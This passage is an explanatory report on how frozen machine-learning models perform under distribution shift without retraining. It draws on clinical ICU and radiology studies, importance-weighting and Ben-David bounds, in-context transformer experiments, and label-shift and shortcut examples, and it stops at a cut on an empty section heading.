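# Zero-shot robustness to distribution shift: how trained models perform on changed data without retraining

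## What it means for a frozen model to keep working

A machine-learning model learns its parameters from training data and is then used on new data. The usual theory assumes that both sets of data come from the same probability distribution. Distribution shift occurs when they come from different distributions. Zero-shot robustness is the ability to keep giving good answers after such a shift without retraining or labelled examples (inputs paired with their correct answers) from the new setting. A frozen model is one whose parameters stay fixed after training.

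Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, tested a neural network that estimates whether a patient will die in intensive care. The network was trained on data from one Boston hospital and uses 16 routine variables, such as blood pressure, creatinine and age, from the last 48 hours of a stay. They ran it unchanged on records from Bern, Amsterdam and a large group of American hospitals. They measured its performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one who survived. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUROC was 0.942 in Boston, 0.868 in Bern, 0.834 in the American group and 0.489 in Amsterdam.

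The Boston figure is inflated because at least 80% of the test stays there were also in the training data. The team ruled out a mix-up of units as the cause of the Amsterdam figure. When they retrained the Boston network on Amsterdam patients, it reached 0.974, so the Amsterdam records contained the information needed to rank patients. But the retrained network also used inputs rescaled to Amsterdam's data, while the frozen one kept Boston's scaling. Rescaling needs no labels, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap it would have closed without retraining.

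### Source risk and target risk

A predictor $f$ is a function that takes an input $x$ and returns an answer $f(x)$. A distribution $P$ assigns probabilities to pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its correct answer. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ is a number for how bad an answer is; the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a predictor is its average loss over a distribution. If $P$ is the source, the distribution behind the training data, and $Q$ is the target, the distribution in use, then

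$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big], \qquad R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

Both expressions use the same predictor and loss. Training lowers the average loss on a finite sample from $P$. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual justification, which is that this average converges to the source risk as the sample grows. More data from $P$ will never make it converge to $R_Q$ unless the two risks are equal. Any guarantee about the target therefore has to depend on some relation between $P$ and $Q$. Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes, but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Under structural shift, that relation changes, so a rule that was right at the source can be wrong at the target.

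With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is one minus accuracy. *NeuroPlast*, a paper on medical image classifiers, includes a chest X-ray model trained on children in Guangzhou and applied, without retraining, to images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%, so the risk rose about tenfold, from 0.021 to 0.205. The AUROC on the new images was still 0.949, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The problem was the cut-off that turns a score into a diagnosis. With that cut-off, the model caught 99.4% of the pneumonias but also flagged about four in ten of the normal images. AUROCs, including those from the intensive care study, therefore don't measure risk as the formula defines it, and a model can have both a good AUROC and a high risk.

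A frozen model's error is not always higher on changed data than on the data it was trained on. In *External validation of a top-ranked model from the RSNA pulmonary embolism detection*, Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026) tested a model for detecting blood clots in the lungs on scans from 1,038 patients in Dresden. It scored an AUROC of 0.94, compared with the 0.89 its developer had reported. They excluded scans with ambiguous radiology reports, which probably made the test easier. They also cite a review in which 81% of radiology algorithms did worse on outside data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.1 AUROC or more.

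The same model can show a clear drop in performance at one new site and an uncertain one at another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a classifier on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC was 0.802 on new patients there, 0.717 at the US National Institutes of Health and 0.756 in Indiana. The Indiana drop was not statistically significant, but that set had only 39 pneumonia images, too few to reliably detect a moderate drop.

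### Three uses of "zero-shot"

The oldest use of "zero-shot" concerns classes absent from training. *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer* (2013) gives the example of a person who can recognise a Segway on first sight after only reading about a two-wheeled, self-balancing electric vehicle. The paper's classifier likewise had to recognise categories, such as "truck" and "cat", without any training images of them.

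The term "zero-shot" gained a broader use with general pretrained models, which people apply to tasks the models weren't specifically trained for. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with their captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short text for each candidate class and picks the closest match. It reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using any of the collection's 1.28 million training examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on the language model GPT-3, used "zero-shot" only for prompts with an instruction and no worked examples.

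Pardo and colleagues use the word in yet another way. Their network performs the same task in Amsterdam as in Boston, with the same possible outputs, and only the data differ. This report is about running a frozen model on changed data in this sense.

Zero-shot robustness overlaps with the use of general pretrained models when the task is not new. The CLIP paper illustrates the distinction with two datasets. Reading house numbers from street photographs is a definite task, so a test on such photographs measures whether the model can do it. CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, does not correspond to a particular task, so the paper considers a zero-shot score on it more a test of robustness to distribution shift. The boundary is not sharp because it depends on what the pretraining data contained.

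### Information about the target

"Zero-shot" rules out labelled target examples, but several kinds of information remain between that limit and complete ignorance.

| Available from the target | Typical approach | Parameters after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Domain generalisation | Fixed |
| A verbal description | Zero-shot prompting | Fixed |
| Unlabelled inputs | Test-time adaptation | Change, without labels |
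| A few labels | Fine-tuning | Change, to fit the labels |

Domain generalisation means training on one or more source domains, such as several hospitals, to perform well on domains the model has never seen. All of this training happens before the target data appears. Tamang and colleagues use this criterion to distinguish it from domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled target inputs, and from transfer learning, which uses labelled ones. Test-time adaptation also uses unlabelled target inputs, but it uses them to change a model already in service, so the model is no longer frozen even though the method needs no target labels.

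A verbal description gives the model information that can change its accuracy. Putting the class name into the phrase "A photo of a …" raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 such phrases added another 3.5. Part of the reason is that class names can be ambiguous. "Boxer" is a breed of dog in one dataset, but without context it suggests an athlete. For satellite images, it helped to mention that the picture came from a satellite, which is a fact about the target distribution. Choosing the wording by its score on labelled target images also uses information from those labels.

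Target labels can also be used to choose a model's cut-offs. The Dresden team set the cut-offs using the Dresden labels, so the model's AUROC there is a zero-shot result, but its sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.97 strictly are not. For the presence of any clot, the chosen cut-off was 0.50, which could have been guessed without labels. Measuring target risk also requires labels, but only to evaluate the model.

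One way to judge a frozen model is by how much labelled local data a new model would need to match it. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compares frozen and locally trained models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A convolutional network trained in Bern and run unchanged on the Boston data had an AUROC of 0.665. The same kind of network trained from scratch in Boston reached 0.523 with 5% of the local training data, 0.686 with 10%, and 0.750 with all of it. A new network would therefore need somewhere between 5% and 10% of the Boston training data to match the frozen one. On the American multi-hospital data, 5% of the local data was already enough to outperform the frozen Bern network, with an AUROC of 0.624 against 0.610.

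### Frozen models that read examples

Some models use labelled examples without changing a single parameter. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables, usually synthetic ones, for use on new tables without further training. In the notation of *VIP-COP* (2026), a paper on choosing the examples for such models, the network computes

$$q_\theta(y \mid x, C),$$

where $x$ is the new input, $C$ is a context of labelled rows and $\theta$ stands for the frozen parameters. More generally, in-context prediction is prediction that depends on examples or history read at the moment of use, with the parameters unchanged. A different $C$ turns the same network into a different predictor, with a different target risk. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, believe that the mechanism is largely retrieval: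 the network finds the rows most relevant to the new input and combines their labels.

Whether a test is zero-shot therefore depends on where the context comes from. If a bank supplies last year's labelled transactions and asks about this year's, the test is zero-shot because the model has only source labels. Adding some of this year's labelled transactions to the context gives the model target labels, so the test is no longer zero-shot, even though nothing has been trained. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) varied the training data on eight real tasks from 10,000 rows to around ten million, with test data that mostly came from a later period. Recent tabular foundation models often improved with more context, in some cases up to about a million rows. On a few tasks, however, the gains levelled off or reversed for some models. Adding validation rows that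 resembled the test data improved the predictions, but they still got worse as the number of training rows grew.

In time-series classification, a common "zero-shot" test freezes a pretrained encoder and trains a small classifier on top of it with labelled data from the new task. Fang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification*, object that this still involves training, and they give the model the labelled set as context instead. Their method avoids training a classifier but still uses the labels, so judged by the information available to the model, it belongs with the few-label methods. Their main version also fits a small adapter on the training portions of the benchmark datasets.

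Forecasting is the hardest case to classify. *Chronos-2* (2026) describes a pretrained forecaster that works directly from a new series' history, without training on it. But each past value is the correct answer to an earlier forecasting question, so the history supplies target labels, and after a shift it gradually fills with post-shift ones. Without the history, the model would have nothing to forecast from. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) resolves this by defining zero-shot forecasting as the setting, in which the series played no part in training, and in-context learning as the way the model adapts within it. This convention works as long as the model's other inputs are reported. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting*, point out that a forecaster that also retrieves similar series from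 an outside store can be given the same label as one that uses only the history. They want leaderboards to rank the two separately.

### Three meanings of "robust"

People call a model robust when its target accuracy is high, when its accuracy drops little, or when its target accuracy is higher than expected from its source accuracy. These criteria can conflict. In the table, the accuracies of models A and B come from an example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020). Model C and the expected values are invented to complete the table.

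| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Drop | Expected on target | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.68 | +0.07 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.77 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

B is narrowly the best choice for someone who has to use a model on the target today. C has the smallest drop in accuracy, but only because it guesses at random between two possible answers. No shift can hurt it, since it ignores the input. A third approach is to compare each model's target accuracy with that of ordinary models with the same source accuracy. A clearly exceeds this baseline, while B falls slightly below it. Taori and colleagues call the excess effective robustness, and they prefer this measure because it separates coping with the shift from simply being a better model.

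A small drop can also mislead when a model performs better than chance. Pardo and colleagues also tested a network that predicts discharge within 48 hours. Its AUROC fell by 0.065 between Boston and Amsterdam, from 0.716 to 0.651. The mortality network lost slightly more between Boston and Bern, 0.074, but its AUROC of 0.868 in Bern was still far better than the discharge network's in Amsterdam. Of the three destinations, Amsterdam was the worst for the mortality network and the best for the discharge network, so calling a hospital "far" from Boston, or a network robust, makes little sense without naming the task.

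### Adversarial robustness and anomaly detection

Adversarial robustness concerns an attacker who alters each input by a small amount $\delta$, chosen to do the most harm. The quantity of interest is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(X+\delta),Y)\Big],$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. The altered inputs depend on the model under attack, whereas a hospital's patients are the same whichever model it installs. Success at one problem need not carry over to the other. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, adversarial ones included, was at most a weak guide to robustness on unmodified photographs from new sources. There was an exception for video: adversarially trained models were more consistent than expected across nearly identical frames.

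Detecting unusual inputs is a different task from robustness, because a detector outputs a warning instead of an answer. If a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of a fox, neither of its answers can be right, so the best response is to reject the picture. But a robust classifier would label a dog in a raincoat "dog", so rejecting that picture would be a failure. The strangeness of an input is also an unreliable sign of error. In the Bern records, 5 of the mortality network's 16 inputs were missing and the researchers filled them with constants, while only one was missing in Amsterdam. A detector that looked for missing variables would have given a stronger warning in Bern, even though the network ranked patients well there.

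## When only the inputs change

A spam filter trained on the mail of one group of users may later have to sort the mail of someone new. As Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) note in *A theory of learning from different domains*, every user receives a different distribution of email, but users generally agree on what is spam. If they agree completely, the filter faces a covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, give the exact definition. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probability, or probability density, of the input $x$ at the source and at the target. Then

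$$P(x,y)=p(x)\,P(y\mid x), \qquad Q(x,y)=q(x)\,P(y\mid x).$$

The factor $P(y\mid x)$, which links inputs to answers, is the same in both.

Covariate shift often comes from how people collect data. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) describes training sets that are biased because some observations are harder to obtain than others. A training set with equal numbers of examples from every class typically produces label shift instead. Unlike covariate shift, label shift usually changes $P(y\mid x)$. For example, an ambiguous email is more likely to be spam in a mailbox that is mostly spam.

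Whether a change counts as covariate shift also depends on which variables the model receives. Suppose the risk of a disease depends on a symptom and rises with age, and a hospital's new patients are older. Only the inputs have changed for a model that receives both variables, but if a model receives only the symptom, the same symptom now goes with a higher risk, so the relation between the symptom and the disease has changed.

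### Why a frozen model can survive

Let $r(x)$ be the expected loss of the frozen model $f$ at one particular input:

$$r(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),Y)\mid X=x\big].$$

The source risk is the average of $r$ over source inputs, and the target risk is its average over target inputs. If $r(x)$ is small for every input that can occur in the target data, the target risk is small no matter how much the input frequencies change. Expecting this of a model trained only on source data means assuming that the rule is unchanged, that the target inputs lie within the source support, and that the model learned the rule for all of those target inputs.

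If the rule changes, $r(x)$ changes too, and the model can fail on kinds of input it handled correctly before. Source data can't show this failure, because their labels all follow the old rule. Models that rely on shortcuts, such as the background of a photograph, often fail this way.

If some target inputs fall outside the source support, the source data provide no evidence about the rule there. Two rules can agree on every source input and disagree on all the others, so choosing between them requires an assumption.

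The model can also fail on inputs that are present but rare in the source. Training lowers the average loss, and a kind of input that makes up 1% of the source adds at most one percentage point to the average error. A model can get every such input wrong and still score very well on new source data.

### Target risk as reweighted source risk

Multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$ turns the target risk into an average over the source:

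$$R_Q(f)=\int q(x)\,r(x)\,dx=\int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,r(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\big[w(X)\,r(X)\big], \qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The ratio $w(x)$ is the importance weight of an input. A weight of 10 means that the input is ten times as common at the target as at the source. The derivation holds however good or bad the model is, but it requires the rule to be unchanged, so that $r(x)$ is the same function at the source and the target. It also requires $p(x)>0$ wherever $q(x)>0$, because otherwise the ratio divides by zero.

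Suppose a classifier misclassifies 2% of easy inputs and 30% of hard ones. Easy inputs make up 95% of the source data and half of the target data.

| Inputs | Source share | Target share | Weight | Error rate | Part of source error | Part of target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 50% | 0.53 | 2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Hard | 5% | 50% | 10 | 30% | 1.5% | 15.0% |
| All | 100% | 100% | | | 3.4% | 16.0% |

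The total error rises from 3.4% to 16%, although the classifier is no worse on either kind of input. A shift in the other direction, to 99% easy inputs, would lower the error to 2.3%. A developer who relies on source scores can also choose the wrong model. A second classifier with a 4% error rate on both kinds of input does slightly worse than the first on the source data but makes only a quarter as many errors on the target data.

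Someone who knew the weights could estimate the target error from source labels alone, but the estimate would be noisy. In a sample of 1,000 labelled source examples, only about 50 are hard, and each counts ten times. The standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.6 percentage points for the estimate of source error and 3.8 points for the reweighted estimate of target error.

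The largest weight gives a simple bound on the damage:

$$R_Q(f)\le w_{\max}\,R_P(f).$$

Here the bound is 10 × 3.4% = 34%, about twice the true target error. The bound uses only the total source error, so it must hold for even the worst division of that error between easy and hard inputs. In the worst case, a classifier that is perfect on easy inputs and wrong on 68% of hard ones has the same 3.4% source error and a target error of exactly 34%.

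When the target leaves the source support, the bound is empty. An input with $p(x)=0$ and $q(x)>0$ has an infinite weight, and the source risk is the same whatever the model does there. With the 0-or-1 loss, a weaker bound remains if only a share $\epsilon$ of target inputs falls outside the support:

$$R_Q(f)\le w_{\max}\,R_P(f)+\epsilon,$$

where $w_{\max}$ is now the largest weight inside the support. The added term assumes that the model gets every outside input wrong.

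Inputs with many variables can easily fall outside the source support. For example, suppose an input has ten independent variables, each spread evenly between −1 and 1 at the source and between −1.1 and 1.1 at the target. Each variable falls outside its old range only about 9% of the time, but at least one of the ten does so in about 61% of target inputs, which puts those inputs outside the source support.

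### A line fitted to a curve

Suppose the rule is $y=x^2$, with no noise. Source inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and target inputs over [1, 2]. The model can only draw straight lines. Fitted by least squares to unlimited source data, its slope is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The intercept is the mean of $x^2$ minus the mean of $x$, which is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The fitted line is therefore $x-\tfrac16$, and its mean squared errors are

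$$\int_0^1\Big(x^2-x+\tfrac16\Big)^2dx=\frac{1}{180}, \qquad \int_1^2\Big(x^2-x+\tfrac16\Big)^2dx=\frac{241}{180}.$$

The target error is 241 times the source error, even though the rule is the same. At $x=2$ the line predicts 1.83, but the correct value is 4. More source data would not help, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount. A quadratic model fitted to the same data recovers $x^2$ and has no error on the source or the target.

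The quadratic succeeds because of an assumption that can't be tested with the source data. If the true rule equaled $x^2$ up to 1 and then stayed flat, the source data would be exactly the same, but the quadratic would fail on [1, 2].

Noise makes even the right model less reliable outside the support. Suppose each answer has random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and the source sample has $n$ examples. For large $n$, the fitted quadratic's mean squared distance from the true curve is about $3\sigma^2/n$ on [0, 1] and about $255\sigma^2/n$ on [1, 2], 85 times as much. This error shrinks towards zero with more source data, but the straight line's does not.

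### When reweighting the training data helps

A model class is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true rule, as when straight lines are used to fit $x^2$. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that a learner with plenty of data should reweight its training examples under covariate shift if its model class is misspecified, but not otherwise.

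Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short version of the argument. Consider a model $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ that assigns a probability to each possible answer, and take as its loss the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Suppose that some parameter value $\theta^*$ reproduces the true rule. Then at any single input $x$, the expected loss of another value $\theta$ exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by

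$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(Y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta}(Y\mid x)\big]=d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\ge 0.$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. No parameter value does better than $\theta^*$ at any input, so none does better on average over any distribution of inputs. With enough source data to estimate $\theta^*$ accurately, ordinary training therefore also finds the best parameters for the target.

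A misspecified model cannot match the true function everywhere, so its best fit depends on where the inputs fall. In a modified version of the example, 90% of source inputs fall in [0, 1] and 10% in [1, 2], while all target inputs still fall in [1, 2]. The ordinary least-squares line then has a target error of 0.285. The importance weights are 0 on [0, 1] and 10 on [1, 2], and fitting with them gives the line $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$, whose target error is 1/180, about 51 times smaller. However, this line has an error of 241/180 on [0, 1], so it would be a poor choice for source data. Fitting the quadratic model gives $x^2$ with or without weights. If the data were noisy, weighting would only discard nine-tenths of them.

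With unlimited data, a flexible enough model doesn't need reweighting. But a large network trained on a few thousand examples may still fit mostly the common inputs and learn the rare ones badly.

Computing the weights requires $q(x)$, or at least a sample of unlabelled target inputs to estimate them from. The strict zero-shot setting provides neither, and using such a sample would be a form of adaptation.

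Even then, reweighting can go wrong. According to Liu and Ziebart, it tends to work well when the two distributions are fairly similar and training examples are plentiful. Otherwise a few examples, or even one, can get enormous weights and dominate the result. The usual guarantees for finite samples require the average squared weight, $\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)^2]$, to be finite, and in practice it often isn't.

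Liu and Ziebart build on a more cautious method, which matches the statistics of the source data but otherwise makes the predictor as uncertain as possible on the target. With many input variables, its predictions can become almost uniform and therefore useless. In a two-dimensional simulation with 5% label noise, they varied how far the method extended source patterns into the wider target region. Full reweighting gave confident predictions everywhere but had a worse loss than an intermediate setting.

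### The Ben-David bound

Importance weights respond to every difference in the inputs, including differences that the model ignores. All of next year's email lies outside the support of this year's if the date is one of the inputs. A filter that makes no use of the date is unaffected. Ben-David and colleagues therefore measure the shift only through the classifiers that the learner could have chosen. For any classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ of two-way classifiers, with error rates $\varepsilon_S$ at the source and $\varepsilon_T$ at the target, they prove that

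$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda,$$

where $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the two input distributions. The divergence in the middle is

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{D_S}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-\Pr_{D_T}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big|.$$

The divergence is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often a pair disagrees on the source and how often it disagrees on the target. The last term, $\lambda$, is the source error plus the target error of $h^*$, the classifier in the class that minimizes this sum.

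The bound follows from combining three facts. On the target distribution, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong.

| Term | Meaning | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon_S(h)$ | Source error of the classifier | Labelled source examples |
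| $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ | Change in the inputs, as far as the class can register it | Unlabelled inputs from both |
| $\lambda$ | Combined error of the best joint classifier | Labelled examples from both |

In the strict zero-shot setting, a developer can estimate only the source error. With unlabelled target inputs, the developer can also estimate the divergence, but this adds a term for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow. Estimating $\lambda$ requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues do not assume that the labelling rule stays the same, and a change in the rule can increase $\lambda$, which is zero if the rule is unchanged, free of noise and contained in the hypothesis class.

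The divergence-based bound can be much looser than the weight-based one. In the example of easy and hard inputs, a rich class contains two classifiers that disagree on exactly the hard inputs, which make up 5% of the source and 50% of the target. Half the divergence is then 45 percentage points, and the bound is 48.4% plus $\lambda$. The bound based on the largest weight is 34%, and the true error is 16%. A high bound is therefore not evidence that a model will fail.

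### Pretrained transformers inside and outside the support

Researchers have recently tested these ideas on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, using problems whose true rule is known. In these in-context tests, the network's weights stay fixed, but the prompt lists labelled examples of the new problem before the unlabelled input, so the tests are not strictly zero-shot.

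In these experiments, the inputs can shift, and so can the task, meaning the function that links inputs to answers. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) treat testing a network on tasks outside the part of the task space it was trained on as analogous to testing a model on new inputs.

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a guarantee for shifts within the support. Let $\pi$ be the distribution of tasks in pretraining and $\mu$ the distribution at test time. They bound the network's avoidable error by two terms. The first comes from imperfect pretraining and is proportional to

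$$\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence. The quantity under the root is the average squared importance weight again, this time over tasks. A large enough network with enough pretraining data can make this term as small as desired. The second term depends on the number of examples in the prompt and the difficulty of the task, and it falls at the best possible rate as the prompt gets longer. If some test tasks lie outside the pretraining support, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the guarantee lapses. Even within the support, a larger shift demands a larger network and more pretraining, so fine-tuning may still help a network of fixed size.

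In simulations added to their paper in 2026, Ma and colleagues pretrained a transformer on random functions of varying smoothness, built from coefficients between −1 and 1. At test time, they drew some coefficients only from between 0 and 1, so every test function could also have occurred in pretraining. The errors were close to those without the shift, and both were lower for smoother functions, which are easier to predict.

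Results are much worse outside the support of the training data. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on polynomials whose inputs and coefficients were between −1 and 1, then tested them with a wider range of coefficients. There was no noise, and the examples in the prompt determined the polynomial, so the correct answer was always the same function of the prompt. This makes the change a covariate shift if the whole prompt counts as the input. Ordinary least squares, given the same examples, stays exact at every range. The table shows the transformers' mean squared error on straight lines.

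| Range in training | Test coefficients within ±1 | ±3 | ±5 | ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| ±5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| ±10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.49 |

Part of the increase in error comes from the larger answers. Naim and colleagues also divided the error by the average squared answer, so that a model that always answers 0 scores 1. On this scale, the error of the network trained on ±1 still rose from almost 0 to 0.15 at ±3 and 0.65 at ±10. Widening the training range moved the failure to larger coefficients but reduced accuracy on the original range. A network trained on ±100 had errors above 2,000 even on coefficients from its training range, although the researchers note that its training answers were also far larger and more variable.

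Another experiment shifted only the inputs, which had ten variables, and used small random neural networks to supply the answers. When the input range tripled from ±1 to ±3 with each function held fixed, the normalised error rose from 0.229 to 0.768. Only one input in 59,049 still fell within the original range on all ten variables. Tripling the random networks' inputs tripled their outputs, so dividing every number in a shifted prompt by three would have produced a prompt of the kind seen in training, but the transformer had not learned to use this property.

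Naim and colleagues trace part of the failure to the design of the network. Standard transformers rescale their internal values just before the output, which keeps every prediction within fixed limits, while a non-constant polynomial can grow without limit. The network can therefore fit the polynomial closely on the training range but cannot keep matching it far outside that range. Removing the rescaling and retraining raised the error at ±10 from 27.06 to 35.98. They also found that as the new input moved away from the training range, the network's first layer drew on fewer parts of the prompt, down to the equivalent of about two at nine times the range. Forcing the network to spread its attention more evenly did not restore its accuracy.

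Some changes to the inputs are much less harmful than others. In *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, Demir and Dogan (2025) analyse a simplified transformer on linear problems. They find it robust to a change in the inputs' average but sensitive to a change in their covariance, which describes how widely the inputs spread and how they vary together.

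Transformers can sometimes generalise beyond the support of their training distribution. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, represent each task as a vector and measure a shift by the angle between the training and test tasks. Transformers pretrained on tasks from several subspaces (flat slices through the space of tasks) generalised across all angles, even to tasks with zero probability in training. The error did depend on the angle when the pretraining tasks came from a single Gaussian distribution. How far a transformer generalises therefore depends on the structure of its pretraining tasks as well as their range.

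## When the relation between inputs and answers changes

Some words that are slurs in most conversations are friendly when members of the targeted group use them among themselves. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) gives this example from abusive text detection. A filter whose only input is the text has to give a message the same label no matter who wrote it. On a forum with different speakers, that message has a different chance of being abusive, so $P(y\mid x)$ changes even if the messages look the same as before.

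Structural shift has no single agreed definition. Michel describes the categorisation of shifts as an open research problem. Some accounts state the change as a formula, while others name its cause in the world, such as the passage of time. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, write of "structural distribution shifts" in high-stakes fields without defining the phrase. Here the term covers any change in $P(y\mid x)$, or in the process that generates a variable from its causes. The formula-based categories differ in which factor of the joint distribution changes:

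| Name | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Frequency of inputs, $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ |
| Label shift | Frequency of answers, $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ |
| Concept shift | Relation of answers to inputs, $P(y\mid x)$ | $P(x)$ |

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, consider almost all real shifts to be an unknown mixture of the three types in the table.

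### Label shift

Label shift is a suitable assumption when the answer causes the input. A disease causes symptoms, so the symptoms may be much the same whether the disease is common or rare. Suppose a test gives the right result for 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and 90% of healthy people (its specificity). The table shows the test's results for 10,000 people as the prevalence falls from 10% to 1%.

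| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive result | 900 | 90 |
| Ill, negative result | 100 | 10 |
| Healthy, positive result | 900 | 990 |
| Healthy, negative result | 8,100 | 8,910 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 50% | 8% |

The test is as accurate as before, but a positive result is now much less likely to be correct. At the lower prevalence, telling everyone they are healthy would be right 99% of the time.

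The accuracy stays constant only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, accuracy is $\pi$ times the sensitivity plus $(1-\pi)$ times the specificity. A classifier with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an accuracy of 91.5% at a prevalence of 10% but only 77.5% at 50%, even though its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

A frozen model that outputs probabilities is easy to correct for label shift if someone knows the new label frequencies. Bayes' rule gives

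$$\frac{Q(y=1\mid x)}{Q(y=0\mid x)}=\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)}\cdot\frac{q(1)/q(0)}{p(1)/p(0)}.$$

In the example, the odds of illness after a positive result were 1 to 1 at the source. The last factor is (1/99)/(1/9), or 1/11, so the new odds are 1 to 11, which is a probability of 8%. This correction needs the prevalence but no labelled patients.

Pure label shift also leaves the AUROC unchanged, because ill people and healthy people each look the same as before. If a frozen model's AUROC falls by more than sampling error can explain, something besides the label frequencies has changed.

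### A shortcut that reverses

Suppose a classifier has to separate two equally common kinds of object by shape and colour. Shape indicates the right kind 75% of the time in both training and use. Colour indicates the right kind 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time in use. Within each kind, the two cues err independently.

| Cues | Share of source | Colour right at source | Share of target | Colour right at target |
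|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 70% | 96% | 30% | 25% |
| Disagree | 30% | 75% | 70% | 4% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

When colour and shape point to different answers in the source data, colour is right three times out of four. The most accurate classifier on this data therefore always follows colour, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 10% in use. A classifier that used only shape would score 75% in both places, but anyone comparing the two on source data would reject it, and more source data would only make them more confident in that choice.

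The target is within the source support, since all four combinations of shape and colour occur in both, but the error on the target is still 90%. Reweighting the source error rates by the target's input frequencies predicts an error of only 19%, because it assumes that the error on each kind of input stays the same.

Colour would still be the better guide if it were right 80% of the time in use. A shortcut becomes the worse guide only when its relation to the answer weakens far enough, in this case when colour is right less than 75% of the time.

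### A limit on every frozen model

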